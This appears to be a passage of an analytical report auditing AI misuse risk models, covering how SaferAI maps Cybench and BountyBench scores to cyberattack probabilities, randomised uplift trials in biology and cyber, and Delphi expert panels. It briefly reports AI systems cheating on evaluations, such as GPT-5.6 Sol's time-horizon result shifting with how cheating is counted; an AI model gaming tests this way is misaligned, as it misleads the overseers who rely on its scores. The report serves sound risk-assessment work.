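Asking for an estimate for every task would have taken too long, so the team selected ten tasks from each benchmark and showed the human experts five of them. The team picked tasks at regular intervals along a ranking from easiest to hardest, sometimes swapping one for its neighbour to cover more kinds of skill. The estimators assumed that an AI system able to solve a given task could also solve every task ranked as easier.

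For Cybench, the ranking follows first solve time. Murray and colleagues call this measure noisy because a tedious task can take a long time without being difficult, and the fastest team is not typical.

BountyBench has no comparable measure, and the size of the reward turned out to be a poor guide to difficulty. The team therefore had a language model produce four rankings:

1. It gave every task a difficulty score.
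2. It estimated how long a person would need for each task.
3. It repeatedly picked the easiest remaining task.
4. It repeatedly picked the hardest remaining task.

The team combined the four lists by Borda count, which adds up each task's positions across the lists. For example, a task placed 3rd, 5th, 4th and 8th totals 20 and ranks as easier than one that totals 26. A cybersecurity expert then ranked some of the tasks as a check.

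An auditor who tried to repeat this would run into two problems. The methodology paper by Murray and colleagues describes only three of the rankings, leaving out the estimate of human time, so following it could produce a different order. The tasks in places 31 and 45 of the final list also have the same title, which describes a flaw in the software package MLflow that lets an attacker run code. The title alone doesn't show whether these are two separate flaws or one listed twice.

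### Fixing the current level

To estimate the risk from late-2025 AI systems, the team had to decide which task on each benchmark marked the limit of the systems' ability. Appendix B of the cyber report explains how the team made that choice.

On BountyBench, the best result the team knew of came from OpenAI's Codex CLI, a coding tool, running the company's o3 model. It had detected 5 of 40 flaws, or 12.5%. In the team's ranking these five were in places 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41, so the system had failed many supposedly easy tasks and solved some supposedly hard ones. To convert this into a single level, the team added the five places together, which gives 113. They then looked for the longest run of tasks, starting with the easiest, whose places add up to no more than 113:

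1 + 2 + 3 + … + 14 = 105, and adding 15 gives 120

The model therefore treats the system as able to solve the first 14 tasks, the last of which is a flaw in the machine-learning library PaddlePaddle ("paddle" in the report). Only two of the five tasks that the system solved are among those 14, so the model includes twelve tasks that the system did not solve and leaves out three harder ones that it solved. The appendix ranks 47 tasks, so a system that scored 12.5% on the benchmark is modelled as able to solve 14 of 47, or about 30%.

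Murray and colleagues describe the procedure as imperfect. They point out that the system had three attempts at each task, which makes it look more capable than it was. But the benchmark's public leaderboard did not yet include newer systems, so the best AI of the time was probably more capable than the result suggests.

The level used with the human experts' estimates also involves an error or an inconsistency. The experts had not seen the paddle task, so the team moved down to the next task they had seen, a flaw in the chat application LibreChat. The appendix text puts this task in place 13, but the table beside it puts it in place 16. The full list has five LibreChat flaws, including one in each of these places, and the table identifies the one in place 16 as the task shown to the experts. Place 16 is above 14, so the team's rule of moving down would have led instead to a much easier task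 in place 3. If the table is right, the human estimate for current AI assumes a system more capable than the rule allows.

The Cybench level has a different problem, because the report gives three scores for what appears to be the same system. Claude Sonnet 4.5, made by the AI company Anthropic, completed 55% of tasks according to the description of the risk model, around 48% according to part of the appendix, and 60% according to the section on choosing benchmarks. The appendix explains the first two. Anthropic tested the model on 37 tasks, and 55% of 37 is about 20. Cybench's online repository contains 42 tasks, two more than in the original paper, so the team assumed that Claude would have failed the other five and divided 20 by 42 to get 48%.

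The report does not show how it arrived at the 60%. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, a document on the model's abilities and risks, confirms that the company used 37 of the original 40 tasks in its test. It gives the overall single-attempt score only in a chart, so the 60% may come from a different reading of the chart or from another source.

The discrepancy could affect the result. If Claude had solved 60% of the 37 tasks, the level would stay the same under the team's method. If it had solved 60% of all 42, it would have reached place 25, and the level would rise from Labyrinth Linguist, which has a first solve time of 43 minutes, to a harder task, Partial Tenacity. An auditor therefore needs to know how many tasks a percentage is based on.

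The researchers tried three ways of converting the Cybench score into a level and called the results almost perfectly consistent. For the human experts' tasks, all three lead to Primary Knowledge, which took the fastest team 11 minutes. For the larger set given to the language-model estimators, two lead to Labyrinth Linguist and one to Primary Knowledge. The method that leads to Primary Knowledge counts only the easy tasks. Claude solved about 99% of those and about half of the medium ones. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues define "can solve" as succeeding more than nine times out of ten. By that definition, Primary Knowledge looks like the better choice, but the published results for current AI use Labyrinth Linguist.

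### What an auditor needs to know about a score

For any evaluation result, the source entry in a parameter record should give the exact version of the AI system, its tools and surrounding software, the number of attempts, whether safeguards were on, the scoring rule, and the version of the task set. Each can change the score, sometimes by more than the difference between two generations of AI systems.

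Evaluation scores depend heavily on the number of attempts and the amount spent. Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5% of Cybench tasks at least once in ten attempts. On CyberGym, it reproduced 28.9% of known vulnerabilities with a limit of $2 per vulnerability, and 66.7% with thirty attempts and no cost limit. Thirty attempts at one task cost about $45. Anthropic argues that repeated attempts better represent a motivated attacker. A criminal group could easily afford $45, so a single-attempt score may be the wrong input for a parameter about what such a group can achieve in a week.

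The software around a model, often called a harness, lets the model run commands and keeps track of its work. The older Claude Sonnet 4 scored higher on CyberGym in Anthropic's tests than in the benchmark's original paper. Anthropic attributed the difference to a better harness and looser limits on how much text the model could process. The paper's score would therefore have understated what an attacker with a good harness could do with the same model.

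An evaluation has to test an AI system with its safeguards in the state that the risk model assumes. SaferAI assumes that attackers have full access to a system's dangerous abilities, either because they bypassed its safeguards or because they modified a freely available model. A test in which safeguards block some requests would not measure what these attackers could do. Safeguard policies also differ between systems from the same company. According to *Section 3*, a set of online notes on the cyber chapter of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, the company's safeguards did not block exchanges with that model because only trusted defenders had access. Anthropic planned to block prohibited uses in later models for the public.

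Companies sometimes revise results after publication, so the record should also include the edition of the document. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 originally showed results on the public test set of ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning benchmark. Anthropic later replaced them with results on a partly private set and corrected its account of the training data, which had in fact included the public test set. Without the correction, an auditor could have mistaken the model's familiarity with the tasks for ability.

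The scoring rule includes how to treat cheating, meaning cases where a system gets the right answer in a way the testers did not intend. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6, better detection of cheating lowered a score on BrowseComp, a web research benchmark, from 74.72% to 74.01%. The effect was far larger in a test by METR, an organisation that measures AI systems' "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a system completes half the time. METR's June 2026 result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted cheating. A risk model that used the time horizon as an input would therefore need to specify the counting rule.

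Under STREAM, a proposed standard for chemical and biological evaluations, developers would disclose what a test measures, how they ran it and how the result informed their decisions, so that outsiders can judge how rigorous the test was. Cyber evaluations could use similar rules. Such a standard would have made the Cybench percentages easier to reconcile, but someone still has to map even a perfectly reported score to a probability, and groups A and B would still have disagreed about the mapping.

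### What happens when AI systems solve everything

Cybench no longer separates the best AI systems from one another, and it would no longer meet the SaferAI team's selection criteria. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of its tasks in May 2024. A page of online notes called *Cybench* lists Anthropic's more recent single-attempt scores on a subset of 35 tasks: 89% for Claude Opus 4.5, 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 100% for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

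BountyBench's remaining headroom is harder to judge. The 12.5% score in the cyber report was already below those of the best systems when the report appeared, and Murray and colleagues said they might run the evaluation themselves in future. An auditor should not assume that the benchmark still has as much headroom as the low published score suggests.

To cover saturated benchmarks, the team asked for estimates of what would happen if attackers had an AI system that could solve the hardest selected tasks, which were Randsubware on Cybench and a flaw in PyTorch Lightning on BountyBench. The mapping therefore gives an estimate for a system with a perfect Cybench score, but the estimate is the same for every such system, however much they differ in ability. An estimator who pictured a system that could only just solve Randsubware may have given a figure that is too low for one that solves it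 easily.

Saturation can also make a system look more dangerous than it is. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues note that a benchmark can become saturated because models have trained on its data. A perfect score would then be weak evidence of their ability to attack an unfamiliar network. An auditor can't tell from the score alone which of the two errors is larger.

Updating only one of the two benchmarks would also make the risk model's total misleading, because the total would mostly reflect which one had been updated. The model has a separate input for each benchmark, and its "current AI" already combines Claude's single-attempt result on Cybench with an OpenAI system's three-attempt result on BountyBench. Raising the Cybench input to the maximum while leaving BountyBench at 12.5% would describe a system that is excellent at cryptography but poor at finding flaws in real software.

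Saturation does have the advantage of turning estimates about a hypothetical system into claims about the present. In the pilot, the experts estimated that access to a system that saturated Cybench would raise a criminal group's chance of deploying malware from 25% to between 40% and 65%. Such systems now exist. Murray and colleagues propose comparing predicted increases with actual losses from year to year, and reviewing the model if the increase doesn't appear. The comparison would have to allow for who can use the systems, since the estimates assume that attackers have full access to them.

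### Whether cyber ranges are a better input

A cyber range is a simulated network in which an AI system must carry out a multi-step attack, such as breaking into one machine, moving to others and stealing data. This resembles the sequence of steps in a risk model much more closely than separate puzzles do. The UK's AI Security Institute uses ranges to test frontier systems, and Anthropic has published results from ranges it developed with Carnegie Mellon University.

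Anthropic's ranges had 25 to 50 machines each. Anthropic recorded whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 obtained at least one critical asset, what share of the assets it obtained, and in how many of five trials it succeeded. Sonnet 4.5 was the first model to succeed on a network of 30 machines running a vulnerable version of Apache Struts, a tool for building web applications. No model obtained any assets on five other ranges. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5 lacked an ability critical to mostly autonomous attacks, and that this greatly reduced the risk of catastrophic harm.

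SaferAI's models require the probability of each step given that the previous one succeeded. Testers can estimate this directly from runs on a range if they record how far each run gets. For example, if 20 runs gain control of one machine and 8 of them go on to reach a second, the estimated probability for that step is 0.4. This calculation isn't possible with Cybench, because its tasks are not stages of one attack.

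But five trials are far too few for a precise estimate. Three successes in five are compatible with a true success rate between about 15% and 95% (95% confidence interval). Even five failures leave considerable doubt, since a system that succeeds 45% of the time would fail five times in a row about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). More trials would narrow these intervals, but only for the network the testers built. Real companies' software and defences vary, and a test network without people watching for intruders would tend to make attacks look easier than they are.

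A range that tests an AI system on its own also leaves out the people who use AI in a misuse model. A criminal can take over when the system gets stuck. Anthropic reports that one criminal used Claude to run a large data-extortion scheme that would previously have needed a whole team. Claude can therefore still help attackers even if it fails to complete an attack alone.

The UK institute's ranges would be a better input than Cybench for technical steps such as moving through a network, if the institute published results for each step and from enough runs. The other parameters would still require judgement, because a range cannot measure how many people will become criminals because AI makes crime easier, how often they will attack or how much a victim will pay.

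### How the link performs on the three tests

These grades apply to an auditor who has only the published papers and company documents.

| Test | Cybench pilot | Nine cyber scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Trace back | Partly met. The appendix gives individual estimates, but the baseline comes from a study that was still forthcoming. | Partly met. The report names its benchmarks and sources, but the 60% Cybench score has no derivation. |
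| Recompute | Partly met. An auditor can recalculate the means, but has to guess some settings behind the fitted curve. | Partly met. The calculation for BountyBench leads to the paddle task as published, but the LibreChat level depends on which of two ranks is right. |
| Trace forward | Met. Only one probability depends on Cybench, and without the benchmark it returns to 25%. | Partly met. The report sets out which benchmark informs which parameter for its ransomware example, but has no alternative estimates to use if a benchmark is withdrawn. |

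The SaferAI team could fix the conflicting ranks and percentages with a short correction. The disagreement between groups A and B is harder to resolve because it concerns how much a system that solves puzzles would help a real criminal. In the pilot, Murray and colleagues recommended measuring that help more directly through uplift studies.

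## Uplift studies as a source of probabilities

The most reliable uplift studies are randomised trials, which randomly assign participants to work with or without the AI. Any differences between the two groups in talent, experience and motivation are then due to chance, so a difference in results too large to be chance is an effect of the AI. The risk model can take its baseline from the group without AI and its value with AI from the other group, and no expert has to judge what a benchmark score would mean for a human attacker.

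Comparisons without random assignment are harder to interpret. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports on NeuroGrid, a 72-hour hacking contest in which teams with AI completed challenges at a significantly higher rate than human-only teams. But teams apparently chose their own category, so better hackers may have been more inclined to enter with AI. The analysis also excludes the 28% of human-only teams and 23% of AI teams that didn't attempt any challenges.

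Even a perfect trial measures uplift only for its own participants, tasks and AI systems. A modeller who uses the result has to assume that attackers would gain about as much as volunteers, that the tasks resemble the steps of an attack, and that newer AI systems would help about as much as the ones in the trial.

### A trial in a physical laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest randomised trial of its kind. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They used harmless materials to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence.

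The study randomly assigned 76 participants to a group that could use the internet but no language models, and 77 to a group that could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before the assignment. The participants then worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The staff gave them goals but no instructions, and the people who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

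Before the trial began, the researchers registered completion of all three core tasks as their main outcome. The tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. Two more successes in the AI group would have raised the ratio to 1.18.

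Hong and colleagues planned for far more successes than they observed. They chose the size of the trial on the assumption that 18.8% of participants would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. Experts and forecasters in a companion survey had predicted 12% and 27%. At the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so its failure to find a significant difference is weak evidence that AI doesn't help.

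Other results favour AI slightly. The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks. In cell culture, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a difference just short of the usual threshold for significance (P = 0.059). The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. However, the models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

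After seeing the data, the team fitted a statistical model that pools all five tasks and allows for differences in participants' skill. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate by 1.42 for a "typical" task of this kind (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62) and by 1.32 for the three core tasks together (0.69 to 2.35).

### Which ratio goes into the risk model

A modeller using this trial has to choose among these estimates. The table applies each to an invented attack step that succeeds 5% of the time without AI.

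| Estimate | Ratio | Step with AI | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered outcome, three core tasks | 0.79 | 4.0% | 1.2% to 13.1% |
| Later model, three core tasks | 1.32 | 6.6% | 3.5% to 11.8% |
| Later model, typical single task | 1.42 | 7.1% | 3.7% to 13.1% |

The researchers registered the outcome before seeing the results, so they could not have chosen it to fit them, but it depends on only nine successes. The later model uses much more of the data, but it assumes that AI's effect on an easy task, such as measuring out liquids, is evidence of its effect on a hard one. The researchers also chose this model from four candidates after the trial, although all four gave broadly similar pooled estimates.

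The pooled model is probably the better source for a best guess. But if a parameter record contained only "7.1%, from a randomised trial", a reader would not know that the trial's main result was in the opposite direction. The record should list all three estimates and the reason for choosing one. Ideally, the modeller would commit to a choice before the trial ends.

The same statistical model gives a ratio of 1.42 for a single task and 1.32 for the whole sequence. A modeller who divided an attack into three laboratory steps and applied 1.42 to each would multiply the chance of completing all three by 1.42³, or about 2.9. That is more than double the whole-sequence ratio and above its upper limit of 2.35.

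Modellers also have to choose how to apply a trial's result when their risk model has a different baseline. In cell culture, AI raised the success rate by 13.5 percentage points, or by a factor of 1.25, and multiplied the odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by about 1.8. For a step with a baseline of 5%, adding the points gives 18.5%, multiplying the rate gives 6.2%, and multiplying the odds gives 8.6%. The trial can't show which is right because each task had only one baseline.

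### From volunteers to attackers

The participants in the trial were mostly undergraduates, and half studied biological subjects. They received hourly pay and a bonus for finishing, and attended 37 of the 39 sessions on average. Few attackers would be so persistent. In his bioterrorism report for GovAI, Luca Righetti assumes that only about a third of would-be attackers who put in a month of effort would continue for three months.

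The GovAI report, however, calculates from a survey of experts that people who keep trying for at least a year account for 63% of the success that science graduates could expect without AI. An eight-week trial provides little evidence about such people. Participants also could not study outside the sessions or ask other people for help, as an attacker could. The trial may therefore overstate or understate an attacker's chances.

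The tasks also differ from a real attack. The trial supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, and it tested the steps separately rather than as one continuous project. Hong and colleagues warn that their results do not show whether novices could set up a laboratory or complete a whole project on their own.

The record should also include the definition of success. After the trial, but before learning who had been in which group, the team lowered the amount of virus required for success to a fifth of the original figure because participants had received only small quantities of material. The change was reasonable, but the 5.2% and 6.6% figures depend on it.

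Computer-based studies avoid the cost of a laboratory, but they cover different steps. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compares novices who use language models with unaided novices, with experts, and with the models on their own. The last comparison can show how much of a model's ability novices manage to use. A study like this could be the better source for a parameter about planning, but it would be a poor source for one about laboratory work because it doesn't test manual skill. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) named this unwritten practical knowledge as one reason why uplift in biology is hard to quantify and credible baselines are hard to set.

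### A cyber trial and its follow-up

The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned a similar cybersecurity trial from the research organisation RAND. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes 157 participants of varying skill, half of whom had AI tools. Between September 2025 and January 2026, they worked on challenges in network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

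The participants generally struggled even with AI, and almost nobody solved the harder challenges. The uplift was statistically insignificant, according to the summary in RAND's follow-up report, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). As in the laboratory trial, there could still be a real effect. A trial with about 78 people in each group has only about an even chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 20% to 34%. A modeller who used an uplift ratio of 1 would be assuming that AI had no effect, which the trial did not show.

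The result also became outdated quickly. The follow-up finds that AI systems available in April 2026, three months after the trial ended, made offensive cyber capabilities much more widely available, even to people without special expertise. A risk model that still used the trial's result in the summer of 2026 would contain a well-documented parameter that no longer described current AI.

The follow-up's result cannot simply replace the trial's, because the follow-up compares AI agents with humans, whereas the trial compared people with and without AI. If an agent can carry out a step almost alone, the probability of success depends mainly on the agent and less on the user's skill. The modeller would then have to redefine the parameter as well as change its value. A suitable expiry condition for the trial's result would have been "review when an agent solves the harder challenges without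 help".

The laboratory trial has a related problem because its participants could switch freely between models, and OpenAI's GPT-5 became available to them about two weeks before the end. The ratio of 0.79 therefore reflects a changing set of AI systems and can't be attributed to a single version.

### Trials that developers run

AI developers also run uplift studies, but small ones are a weak basis for a probability. Hong and colleagues describe earlier hands-on laboratory studies, including Anthropic's, as rare and either short or limited to ten people or fewer. If a trial had five people in each group, and three succeeded with AI and one without, the AI group would have three times the success rate, but chance alone would produce at least that large an advantage for the AI group about a quarter of the time.

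Other published studies, including one by OpenAI in 2024, tested whether people could find information and write plans. Such a study could inform a parameter about planning an attack. To use it to estimate laboratory success, modellers would also have to judge how often a good plan leads to a working result.

Outside testing does not necessarily make the numbers easier to trace. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested the biological capabilities of OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, but *AI and biological risk*, an article on capability thresholds, finds that the published results lack the context needed to interpret them. SecureBio writes in *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment* that developers give outside testers different amounts of access and often set the scope of the testing. Before using a developer's uplift ratio, an auditor would want at least the number of people in each group, their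 individual scores, the scoring rules and the version of the AI system.

### A risk model based on a hypothetical trial

Righetti's report on epidemics started by lone attackers shows how a trial result can enter a risk model. Its main scenario supposes that AI has crossed two thresholds, each defined by the result of a study that had not taken place. In the first study, a randomised trial, AI raises by 10 percentage points the share of science graduates who produce an influenza virus in a laboratory within three months. In the second, AI helps such graduates write an attack plan that judges rate 7 out of 9.

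The model has six parameters and divides people into three groups: those with a doctorate in laboratory biology, those with a bachelor's degree in a STEM subject (science, technology, engineering or mathematics), and everyone else. Where the table gives three values, they are in that order.

| Parameter | Baseline | With AI | Basis for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the means to try | 150,000; 20 million; 200 million | Same | None |
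| Could make a virus in a laboratory | 20%; 1%; 0.1% | 40%; 11%; 1% | Hypothetical trial for STEM graduates, judgement for the others |
| Would also succeed outside it | 67%; 26%; 26% | Same | Judgement that two effects cancel out |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3; 0.03; 0.01 | 0.3; 0.06; 0.02 | Judgement |
| Chance that a release starts an epidemic | 20% | Same | None |
| Deaths in an epidemic | 2.5 million | Same | None |

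Only the rise from 1% to 11% comes from the hypothetical trial. Righetti explains most of the other changes in a footnote. An AI system that helps graduates this much would probably help people with doctorates too, so he doubles their success rate. More graduates might also attempt an attack if they expected to succeed, so he doubles their willingness to try. He gives no reason there for the tenfold rise in laboratory success among people in the third group.

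The second threshold doesn't change any of the numbers. Better planning should raise the chance of success outside the laboratory, but AI would also let less capable people reach that stage, and Righetti assumes the two effects roughly cancel.

The hypothetical trial accounts for about a third of the modelled increase in epidemic risk. Multiplying the first five parameters within each group and adding up the groups gives a yearly chance of an epidemic of about 0.16% at baseline and 1.14% with AI, close to the published 0.15% and 1.05%. Changing only the graduates' laboratory success raises the baseline chance to 0.47%. The other two thirds of the increase depend on changes that Righetti estimated by judgement. Doubling the graduates' willingness adds 0.34 percentage points, slightly more than the trial result, and no laboratory trial could measure willingness. The six experts who reviewed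 the model also disagreed with Righetti about what the trial implied. Their median estimate of the number of people able to make a virus rose about fivefold, while his rose elevenfold.

The same arithmetic shows that the report's tables give novices' success rates outside the laboratory, although several wrongly label the row as the share of people who would still be caught or stopped. If the figures were failure rates, the chance of an epidemic with AI would be about 2.7%, far from the published figure. Righetti also writes that he adjusted the chance of success upwards to 50%, but the tables give 33% or 26%. These percentages may be different averages of one distribution, since 26% is the midpoint of the published range of 10% to 70% on a logarithmic scale.

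### Putting a real trial into the model

The laboratory trial is the closest real counterpart to Righetti's hypothetical one, though it was shorter and used a harmless virus. The success rate was 1.4 percentage points lower with AI. Applied to the published counts, Newcombe's method, a standard way of comparing two proportions, gives a 95% confidence interval of about −10 to +7 points for the difference. This excludes the +10 threshold, so the AI systems of mid-2025 appear to have fallen short of it on these easier tasks, though newer systems might reach it.

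Multiplying the graduates' 1% baseline for laboratory success by the later model's ratio of 1.32 gives 1.3%. If nothing else changed, the yearly chance of an epidemic would then rise only from 0.16% to 0.17%.

The choice between points and ratios could matter far more in a future trial. Suppose 6.6% of participants succeed without AI, as in the real trial, and 16.6% succeed with it. The gain of 10 points would meet Righetti's threshold, and in his model the estimate for graduates would rise from 1% to 11%. But the success rate with AI would be only 2.5 times the rate without it, and multiplying the 1% baseline by 2.5 gives 2.5%. Righetti's threshold specifies the gain in points but not the success rate without AI.

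An auditor should not treat the trial and the model as independent. Righetti is also a senior author of the trial paper, and two of the trial's advisers, Sarah Carter and Kathleen Vogel, were among the six expert reviewers of his model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, helped to fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, though Hong and colleagues state that funders had no authority over the design. These connections are understandable in a small field, and an auditor should record them as interests.

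Few other published models use trial results as an input. Murray and colleagues mention a companion work by Halstead and Righetti (2025) that also starts from hypothetical results.

### Grades on the three tests

The grades below assume that the auditor has access only to public material.

| Test | The laboratory trial | The GovAI model |
|---|---|---|
| Trace back | Partly met. The registered plans and the analysis code are public, but the data statement lists no results for individual participants. | Partly met. The report names many sources, but the trial is hypothetical and the chance that a release starts an epidemic draws heavily on private conversations with experts. |
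| Recompute | Partly met. Four counts are enough to reproduce the 0.79, but the 1.42 requires individual results. | Partly met. The central values give nearly the published chance of an epidemic, but the auditor has to work out which operational success rate applies. |
| Trace forward | Does not apply, because the paper contains no risk model. | Met. The tables show every value that changes with AI, and readers can enter their own values in a public calculator. |

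## Expert judgement, from people and from language models standing in for them

Benchmarks and trials don't supply every number in a risk model, so modellers ask experts for the rest. A common method is the Delphi study, in which experts make estimates separately, learn one another's reasons and then estimate again. SaferAI ran a Delphi study for one of its nine cyberattack scenarios and used a language model to simulate experts for the other eight.

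### SaferAI's Delphi study

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity specialists who had a strong record in the field or had taken part in similar studies, and nine accepted. The team describes them as a convenience sample, meaning they were recruited because they were available, not because they represented the profession. The team's description of the panel gives no names or employers, so an auditor cannot check whether any of the nine had a financial interest in the answers.

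All nine worked on the scenario in which a ransomware group of about ten people attacks a small or medium-sized company through an internet-facing application. They estimated ten parameters:

- the number of groups and the number of attempts each makes per year
- the chance of success at six steps, from getting into the network to extorting a payment
- the ransom and the cost of recovery

Each expert had to make 50 estimates, one for each parameter at each of five levels of AI ability. The team defined these levels by five benchmark tasks.

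The study followed the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), an established variant of the Delphi method. For every estimate, the experts gave the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, their best guess, and their confidence that the true value lay within the range. The protocol requires that confidence to be between 50% and 100%. It uses these four numbers because people tend to give ranges that are too narrow when asked directly for, say, a 90% interval. The experts also wrote a reason for each estimate.

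The experts made their first estimates individually, in their own time. "Superforecasters", people with unusually good records at predicting events, then led an online discussion that focused on the largest disagreements. After the discussion, the experts individually made a second and final set of estimates. They did not have to agree or revise their first estimates.

In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues estimate that this takes up to a month of part-time work per expert for a single risk model. To reduce the load, the team did not ask about steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time without AI. "Discovery", the step in which attackers map the network they have entered, seems to break this rule, because it is not among the ten parameters even though the published table gives it a probability of about 81%. The table lists almost the same value for current AI and for AI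 that solves every benchmark task, so the team seems to have assumed that AI doesn't help with this step, but the report gives no explanation.

### Where the experts disagreed

The experts' estimates varied much more for quantities, such as the number of groups or the cost of recovery, than for probabilities. For quantities, the disagreement also grew as the benchmark tasks became harder. Murray and colleagues point out that part of the difference in spread may arise because a probability can't exceed 1, while the number of criminals has no such limit.

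Experts can reasonably disagree widely about the number of groups. The modellers' baseline is 10. They started from an estimated 200 ransomware groups of the right size and removed those that attack other kinds of company, use other methods or don't encrypt the victim's data. Some experts thought AI might bring more of the 200 into this kind of attack. If all of them joined, the number would rise twentyfold even if no new criminals took up ransomware. Others thought the main barrier was getting accepted as a partner by one of the organisations that supply ransomware, which isn't a technical problem. One of these organisations, LockBit, asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin.

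Extortion was among the steps experts disagreed about most. Several found it hard to infer an AI system's skill at negotiating a ransom from its hacking ability. Some expected AI to find more damaging data to threaten the victim with, or to help criminals who write poor English. Others thought whether a victim pays depends largely on company policy, and that professional negotiators would outclass any AI.

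For the step in which the attackers encrypt the data, some experts gave nearly 100% for the harder benchmark tasks. They argued that only backups or strong detection software could stop an attacker who had got that far, and that most small companies have neither. But the modellers had set the baseline at 80% assuming that most of these companies do keep backups, though often poor ones. Part of the rise from 80% to nearly 100% may therefore come from a disagreement about the baseline, but it enters the model as an effect of AI.

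### Two odd answers and a measure of confidence

Murray and colleagues report two anomalies. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, and the team suspects they ignored it. Another gave the same answer for all five tasks when estimating one parameter, as if a much more capable AI system would make no difference.

Neither answer is necessarily a mistake, since an expert might think that AI tools waste attackers' time, or that the size of a ransom depends on what the victim can afford. The written reasons should show whether each answer was a mistake, but the report doesn't give them for these two answers. It also doesn't identify the parameters involved, so an auditor can't work out how much the answers affected the result.

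The team also examined whether experts were suitably uncertain. It reasoned that experts whose best guesses are far from the group's should give wider ranges, since several well-informed people disagree with them. For each expert, it calculated the rank correlation between the width of the ranges and the distance of the best guesses from the group's mean. A correlation of 1 would mean that the expert's ranges always widened as the best guesses moved further from the mean, and 0 would mean no relationship. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38.

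These correlations show that the experts used the ranges very differently, which matters because the simulation treats a narrow range as real confidence. They don't show who was right. An expert with a low correlation may have had good grounds for being confident while differing from the group, and the team acknowledges that the whole group could be far from the truth. Mixing recovery costs in dollars with probabilities would also produce a high correlation automatically, because the costs will have both larger ranges and larger distances from the mean. In the report, the team does not say whether it put them on a common scale.

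### Whether a reader can link an estimate to its reason

If all nine experts answered every question in both rounds, the study produced 900 estimates, each with a written reason. The report's Appendix C summarizes the discussion of these estimates in ten short passages, one for each parameter. The passages use phrases such as "some felt" and "general agreement", but they don't give individual estimates or identify the experts, even by anonymous labels.

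A reader therefore can't link an estimate to its reason. The appendix comes closest for the encryption step, where it gives a rough figure (nearly 100%) and the argument for it, but not the number of experts who held this view. Estimates in the much smaller pilot study of March 2025 are easier to trace, since its appendix lists each remaining expert's estimates, often with reasons.

The report also leaves out the human panel's combined values for this scenario, although it has a table of the values the language model produced. Murray and colleagues wrote that they would release the experts' reasons separately. That release would need a label for each expert to be useful to an auditor, who could then follow "Expert 4" through all 50 answers and recalculate the result without that person.

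### A broad question about biological risk

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction, used a larger panel in its 2025 study of biological risk from language models, with 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 experienced forecasters. It also asked them to estimate the final outcome directly, as the yearly chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths.

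Panellists first estimated the chance under current conditions, then the chance if language models reached a stated capability, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The experts' median estimate rose from 0.3% to 1.5% with that capability, then fell to 0.4% when they also assumed safeguards that included screening orders for synthetic DNA. The institute published panellists' reasons along with these medians.

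A median limits the influence of extreme answers, but a modeller can't find the typical expert's uplift by dividing one median by another. Suppose three experts estimate the baseline risk at 0.1%, 0.3% and 3%, and the risk with AI at 1.5%, 0.4% and 6%, respectively. The median rises fivefold, from 0.3% to 1.5%. But the experts' individual increases are 15-fold, 1.3-fold and twofold, so the middle expert thinks AI would double the risk. To calculate an uplift ratio, a modeller needs each expert's pair of answers.

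### Many narrow questions or one broad one

The biological study used the kind of broad question that one reader had urged SaferAI to ask instead of its narrow ones. The result is less useful to an auditor because a single figure of 1.5% can't be broken down into separate estimates. With narrow questions, if an expert changes one answer about extortion, the modellers can recalculate the total.

A broad question lets experts account for changes in the number of attackers and in spending on defence, governments that intervene when losses grow very large, and software makers that use AI to find flaws in their products before attackers do. An expert estimating the chance that an attacker moves from one machine to another cannot include these possibilities in the estimate.

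SaferAI's modellers defend narrow questions by citing studies from the 1980s and 1990s, which found that people estimate better when they break a quantity into parts. They accept that the studies are old and may not apply here, and that combining the parts could undo the gain. They would like to use both kinds of question in future, with the broad one as a check on the narrow ones.

Such a check would take little effort. After the 50 narrow estimates, each expert could answer one more question about total annual losses. The modellers would then compare that answer with the total implied by the same expert's narrow answers. If an expert's narrow answers implied $1 billion but the direct answer was $200 million, the expert could explain the gap, and the explanation might reveal something the model leaves out.

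### Scoring the experts

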